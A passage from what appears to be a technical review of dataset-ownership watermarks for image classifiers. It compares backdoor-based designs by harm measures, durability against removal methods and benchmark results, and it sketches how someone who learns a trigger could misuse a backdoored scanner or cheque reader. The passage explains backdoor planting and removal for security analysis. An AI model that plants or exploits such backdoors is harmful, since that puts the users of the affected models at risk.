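| Values marked per image | Mark added afterwards, AUROC | Mark added afterwards, backdoor success | Separate pixels, AUROC | Separate pixels, backdoor success |
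|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 95.04% | – | 95.04% |
| 500 | 0.951 | 93.11% | 0.997 | 95.03% |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 92.43% | 0.999 | 92.03% |
| 2,000 | 1.000 | 90.37% | 1.000 | 22.46% |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 90.02% | 1.000 | 9.75% |

With 1,000 marked values, detection is almost perfect and the backdoor still works, as Zhu and colleagues intend. A permitted user who trains on the data still gets the same backdoor, but now knows about it. The backdoor fails only when the second mark leaves too few pixels for the poison, and then the owner can't use the backdoor to prove ownership.

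The warning could still help users protect themselves. If only the poisoned images carry the second mark, a permitted user could delete those images and train on the rest. For a typical ownership watermark, that leaves 90% of the dataset. Zhu and colleagues describe a related remedy for "unlearnable" data, which an owner alters so that models can't learn well from it. In their example, a research lab registers with the owner, receives a key, and runs the owner's software to remove the alterations.

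Giving permitted users the key so they can delete the marked images works only if the owner knows who those users are, and the same is true of sending them clean copies. If anyone can download the dataset, publishing the key would let infringers delete the marked images too, while keeping it secret would leave many permitted users without a warning. The owner could instead give permitted users the trigger to test their models and block stamped inputs, but any of them could then attack the others' models.

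The evidence of danger comes from laboratory experiments, and neither *Forging the Unforgeable* nor *ZeroMark* describes a real attack through a dataset watermark. This is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because a company whose model misread an image stamped with the trigger would see what looked like an ordinary mistake and have little reason to suspect the dataset.

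## The designs side by side

Owners can't be sure of keeping a trigger secret, so a fair comparison of the designs starts with how useful the trigger would be to someone who learned it. The table lists this along with each design's harm score, other drawbacks and strength of proof. The figures come from experiments by the designers and their rivals, and are for CIFAR-10 unless the cell names another dataset. H is the harmful degree, and D_p is prediction dispersibility, which can't exceed 2.30 with ten classes.

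| Design | What the owner plants | What someone with the secret can do | Harm measure and score | Benign accuracy lost (points) | Strength of proof | Access the owner needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted backdoor | One fixed wrong answer | Force that answer on almost any image | H 1.00; D_p 0 (BadNets) | 1.0 | p ≈ 10⁻⁵⁴ (ImageNet subset) | Probabilities; labels give weaker proof |
| Untargeted, poisoned-label | Scattered wrong answers | Cause errors, with little choice of answer | H 0.85; D_p 2.25 | 1.9 | p ≈ 10⁻³⁶ | Probabilities |
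| Untargeted, clean-label | Wrong answers in a few classes | Cause errors, with some choice of answer | H 0.89; D_p 1.26 | 5.5 | p ≈ 10⁻¹⁴ | Probabilities |
| Domain watermark | Right answers on images in a secret style | Nothing known, unless the style is a shortcut to one class | H 0.10 | 1.0 | p ≈ 10⁻⁵⁴ | Probabilities |
| EntropyMark | More confidence in the same answer | Perhaps push a wrong answer past a confidence threshold | Prediction consistency | Unclear; up to 5.2 | p = 0.0017 (1,000 images) | Probabilities |
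| Data taggants | Fixed labels for a few noise images | Get those labels by sending the noise | None besides accuracy | 0.0 (ImageNet) | p ≤ 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ (ImageNet) | Ten most probable labels |
| HoneyImage | Memorised training images | Recognise those images as training data | Share of right answers, 0.988 (skin lesions) | No direct figure | AUROC 0.887 per image (skin lesions) | Probabilities |
| Green-token text watermark | A slight bias in word choice | Nothing demonstrated | None | No comparable figure | p ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁶ (94 documents, read ten times) | Most likely next token at every position |

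The p-values allow only a rough ranking of the designs, because the owners sent different numbers of queries and used different tests. The accuracy column has no figure for *HoneyImage*, which claims only "minimal impact on downstream performance".

The last column covers access to the suspect model but not the owner's resources. Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe a strict setting in which the owner has neither the computing power to train comparison models nor a hidden stock of similar data. A poisoned-label backdoor needs neither, since the owner only stamps and relabels some images. Every other image design in the table requires at least one stand-in model, and most require several rounds of retraining. So the watermarks that take the least computing power to make also plant errors most reliably.

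### Counting errors and counting control

The poisoned-label untargeted watermark is barely better than the simple backdoor on one of the two main harm measures and much better on the other. Its harmful degree, a measure Guo and colleagues introduced, is 0.85, compared with 1.00 for the simple backdoor. Its dispersibility, the measure Li and colleagues designed the watermark to satisfy, is 2.25, compared with 0 for the simple backdoor. The two groups used different networks, but that hardly matters here, because harmful degree counts wrong answers while dispersibility measures how evenly the answers spread, and so how little control an attacker has over them.

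The harmful degree can hardly reflect the protection that scattering a model's answers provides. If answers scatter evenly over 200 classes instead of ten, attackers are far less likely to get the answer they want, yet the harmful degree rises from 0.90 to 0.995.

Dispersibility has a different flaw. It is 0 whenever the model gives the same answer to every image of a class, even if that answer is right. A domain watermark that worked perfectly would therefore score 0, like BadNets. At the 90% success rate Guo and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, it could score at most about 0.5. Dispersibility can be used to rank backdoors, but not to compare a backdoor with a watermark that trains the model to give right answers.

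Which measure matters more depends on the use. Suppose an airport's baggage scanner sorts objects into ten classes, one of them "knife". A smuggler who can get the trigger into the scan only needs the model to classify a knife as something else. The harmful degree describes this danger well. If the scanner behaves like the CIFAR-10 models, the smuggler succeeds every time with the simple backdoor and about 85% of the time with the untargeted one.

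Dispersibility is the better guide for a bank's cheque reader, which also has ten classes, the digits. A forger wants the model to read a 1 as a 9, and a targeted backdoor aimed at 9 makes it do so reliably. If the model's answers are scattered evenly instead, the forger succeeds about one time in ten. Many of the other misreadings would gain the forger less, or lower the amount.

Neither number quite measures the forger's best odds, which the bank needs to know. An owner could report those odds directly by giving, for each true class, the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the most common wrong class. Together, that share and the total error rate would cover the risk to both the scanner and the cheque reader.

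### Durability against safety

A backdoor that infringers can't remove helps the dataset's owner, but it also stays in permitted users' models. Neither infringers nor permitted users know the trigger, so they can't easily check whether an attempt to remove the backdoor worked.

Li and colleagues tested the untargeted watermark against fine-tuning, which means further training on clean data. They trained the watermarked models for another 100 epochs on 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, all unaltered. Both versions still misclassified more than 55% of stamped images. The fine-tuning was mild, because it changed only the final layers and froze the convolutional layers, which do most of a network's pattern detection. Pruning the last convolutional layer also left the success rate above 50%, even after the models had lost much of their ordinary accuracy.

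They then tried two methods other researchers had built to repair backdoored models. Mode connectivity repair searches for a cleaner model along a path between two sets of weights. Neural attention distillation makes a fine-tuned copy of the model and trains the original to imitate the copy's internal attention patterns. For EntropyMark, Sun and colleagues used CLP, a pruning method that needs no data and deletes the channels that react most strongly to small changes in the input. The table gives each figure before and after the repair.

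| Watermark | Repair method | Benign accuracy | Watermark success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, poisoned-label | Mode connectivity | 90.59% → 88.17% | 92.30% → 96.20% |
| Untargeted, poisoned-label | Attention distillation | 90.59% → 67.98% | 92.30% → 99.40% |
| Untargeted, clean-label | Mode connectivity | 86.99% → 86.15% | 89.80% → 79.10% |
| Untargeted, clean-label | Attention distillation | 86.99% → 77.13% | 89.80% → 36.00% |
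| EntropyMark | CLP | 87.79% → 55.66% | 82.47% → 48.66% |
| EntropyMark (12-class ImageNet subset) | CLP | 71.35% → 53.30% | 66.70% → 47.53% |

A permitted user who tried to repair a model carrying the poisoned-label watermark would make it worse. Both repair methods lowered its accuracy and raised the share of stamped images it gets wrong. Ordinary error may explain part of that rise, but it doesn't explain a 99.40% error rate on stamped images in a model that still classifies two thirds of plain images correctly.

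Attention distillation did much better against the clean-label version. The repaired model gets about 23% of ordinary images wrong without any stamp. If airplanes, the stamped class, are about as hard as the average image, the stamp now changes the answer on roughly 17% of the images the model would otherwise get right. The true class's probability would then fall by about 0.17 on average, below the owner's margin of 0.25, so the ownership test would probably fail. That would be enough for an infringer, who only needs to defeat the test, but a permitted user has lost ten points of accuracy and still has a model that someone with the trigger can fool about one time in six.

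Making a watermark removable doesn't resolve the conflict in the permitted user's favour, because the owner loses the proof once the watermark's effect is moderately weak, but the user is safe only when the effect is almost gone.

EntropyMark's results are harder to interpret because Sun and colleagues give no p-values for the pruned models. They conclude that the watermark resists CLP because CLP ruins the model, and an infringer would indeed gain little from a CIFAR-10 classifier with 56% accuracy. But an infringer doesn't need CLP, because ordinary random cropping during training already defeats the ownership test. This fragility helps permitted users, because if they crop their images in the usual way, the trigger's average effect on confidence is probably close to zero.

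These results also depend on how hard the testers tried to remove the marks. Shao and colleagues tested dataset auditing in 2025 and found that the field's usual robustness tests are too weak. A more determined infringer or permitted user might remove marks that look durable here.

### When the planted behaviour is a correct answer

The domain watermark seems able to be hard to remove without harming permitted users, because they have no reason to remove a model's ability to recognise a ship in a strange style.

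The watermark seems hard to remove. Guo and colleagues report that fine-tuning had little effect on the watermark or benign accuracy, and pruning lowered both together. When they trained models on the watermarked data with L2D, the method that prepares networks for unfamiliar styles, the ownership test still gave p-values of about 10⁻³³ on CIFAR-10 and 10⁻¹² on Tiny-ImageNet.

Filters that screen a model's inputs for triggers mostly miss the verification samples as well. ShrinkPad caught only 87 of 900 that the model had classified correctly, and SCALE-UP had an AUROC of about 0.58, little better than guessing. Guo and colleagues suggest that SCALE-UP fails because the model processes these samples like any other images it classifies correctly. These misses matter to a permitted user only if the planted behaviour includes incorrect or otherwise harmful outputs.

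That condition may not hold. If the model has also learned that the secret style means "airplane", that shortcut may be as durable and as hard to filter as the rest of the watermark, and so may the small losses on other unfamiliar styles. The conflict therefore remains for any side effects, which the owner may not know about, even though it disappears for the part of the planted behaviour that is correct.

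A durable watermark can also lead to a wrongful accusation, even when all the model's answers are correct. The ownership test shows that a model learned from the dataset, but not whether the developer had permission. Suppose a licensed company sells its model to a customer, who trains it further. If the watermark survives, the owner's test may flag the customer's model even though the customer never used the dataset. Good licence records would resolve this. Making the watermark removable would let the customer avoid the accusation, but an infringer could remove it too.

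### What DWBench measures

Most of the evidence so far comes from the people who proposed the designs. In *DWBench* (February 2026), Ren and colleagues tested 25 watermarks under shared conditions, ten for image classifiers and fifteen for text-to-image models. None of these researchers worked on the untargeted watermark, whose poisoned-label version is the only design in their benchmark that aims to be harmless in the security sense.

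They use two measures of detection. The first is the share of individual test samples that reveal the watermark, with the threshold set so that 5% of samples from unwatermarked models also exceed it. The second is the share of correct verdicts on whole models over five runs.

At a watermarking rate of 1%, or 500 CIFAR-10 images, the untargeted watermark did as well as a targeted one with a faint trigger. Both had a sample-level rate of about 92% and gave correct verdicts every time. At 0.1%, or 50 images, the untargeted watermark's rate fell to 7.07%, barely above the false-alarm level, while the targeted one stayed at 92.48% and still gave correct verdicts. Owners who use the untargeted watermark therefore need to alter more images. But targeted designs carry a risk, because altering 50 of 50,000 images is enough to plant a strong backdoor.

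Ren and colleagues also tested a dataset in which five owners each marked their own part, using the untargeted design with different triggers. A sixth trigger, absent from the training data, had a sample-level rate of 84.67%, close to the 87.52% average for the five used in training. With only one owner, the rate for an unused trigger was 6.93%. They attribute this to the model learning what the triggers have in common.

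This means an owner's test may confirm a theft that never happened. It is also bad for security, although the benchmark paper doesn't draw that conclusion. If an unused trigger disturbs the model almost as much as a real one, an attacker may not need any owner's secret and could use any pattern of the same general kind. The targeted watermark with the faint trigger did not have this problem; its rate for the unused trigger was 2.83%. Several owners' marks would occur together in datasets collected from many sources, so the unused-trigger result may be the most important one in the benchmark for anyone considering the untargeted design.

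When the service returned only its top label, the untargeted watermark's sample-level rate fell slightly, from 90.80% to 86.93%. This suggests that label-only testing, which Li and colleagues had left for future work, is feasible.

The benchmark also shows how average accuracy can hide harm to permitted users. At a watermarking rate of 10%, five of the ten classifier watermarks, including *Sleeper Agent* and the label-consistent attack, lowered benign accuracy by 8 to 10 points. At 1%, none of the five lowered it by more than about 0.3 points. Ren and colleagues suspect that at the higher rate, where most images of one class carry the mark, the model may misclassify that entire class. That would match the size of the drop, because each CIFAR-10 class makes up a tenth of the test images. A fall in accuracy from 93% to 84% could therefore mean that the model no longer recognises one kind of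 object, rather than that it has become slightly worse at recognising all of them.

The fifteen watermarks for image generators did not solve the problem of several owners either. One of them, EnTruth, ties a secret word in the prompt to a fixed template picture. With five owners, its sample-level rate was 59.60% for the real words and 54.67% for a word that nobody had used. Five others are meant to hide a longer message in the generated pictures, but in the main test they recovered only 50% to 62% of the bits, and guessing would recover 50%.

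Ren and colleagues do not measure harmlessness in the security sense. They measure lost accuracy, the quality of generated pictures and the visible distortion of marked ones, but they report neither the harmful degree nor dispersibility, and no experiment gives an attacker the trigger. They recommend "non-destructive" watermarks for future work, by which they mean marks that preserve the data's meaning and the model's accuracy, much as Li and colleagues did in 2020. Their robustness tests for classifiers only hide or distort the model's output probabilities, so they don't show whether a permitted user could remove a backdoor.

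### A data seller's requirements

*Unshaken by Weak Embedding* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, NDSS 2026) is about people who sell data through a broker. A dishonest broker may resell the data and keep the contributors' share. In this scenario the company that trains the model is innocent, because it paid the broker and assumes the contributors were paid. Any backdoor the contributors planted to catch the broker ends up in that company's model.

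They set four requirements: the watermark must work at a watermarking rate of 1% or less, survive common countermeasures, leave accuracy intact and avoid false accusations. They conclude that no earlier design meets all four. The requirements do not include protection from someone who knows the trigger, and "non-harmful" again refers to accuracy.

Some of their criticisms of the earlier designs are stronger than others. They say that untargeted backdoors need a high watermarking rate, but DWBench easily detected one at 1%. They have a stronger point that a poor model may give scattered answers even if it never trained on the marked data, though Li and colleagues reduce that risk by querying only with images the model classifies correctly. They argue that the domain watermark also needs a high rate and may reduce accuracy, whereas Guo and colleagues report a usable mark at 1% and an accuracy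 loss of about one point at 10%. They group data taggants with Radioactive Data and object that this approach requires the owner to first build a copy of the suspect model, which data taggants do not require.

They find that existing defences easily remove single-target backdoors, while untargeted backdoors are more robust. If so, this makes the conflict over durability worse, because untargeted backdoors give an attacker less control but are also harder for a permitted user to remove.

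Wang and colleagues' own watermark, DIP, links the trigger to several labels in fixed proportions, and the owner checks for both the labels and the proportions. It reached an average success rate of 89.4% at a watermarking rate of 1%. In one of their examples, 60% of the marked images carry label A, 20% label B and 20% label C. If a model reproduced those shares for every true class, its dispersibility would be 0.95, about two fifths of the maximum for ten classes, and an attacker who wanted label A would get it 60% of the time. A second version avoids that problem by changing only the model's confidence, not its labels, but as with EntropyMark, it is unclear how this would affect systems that act on a confidence score.
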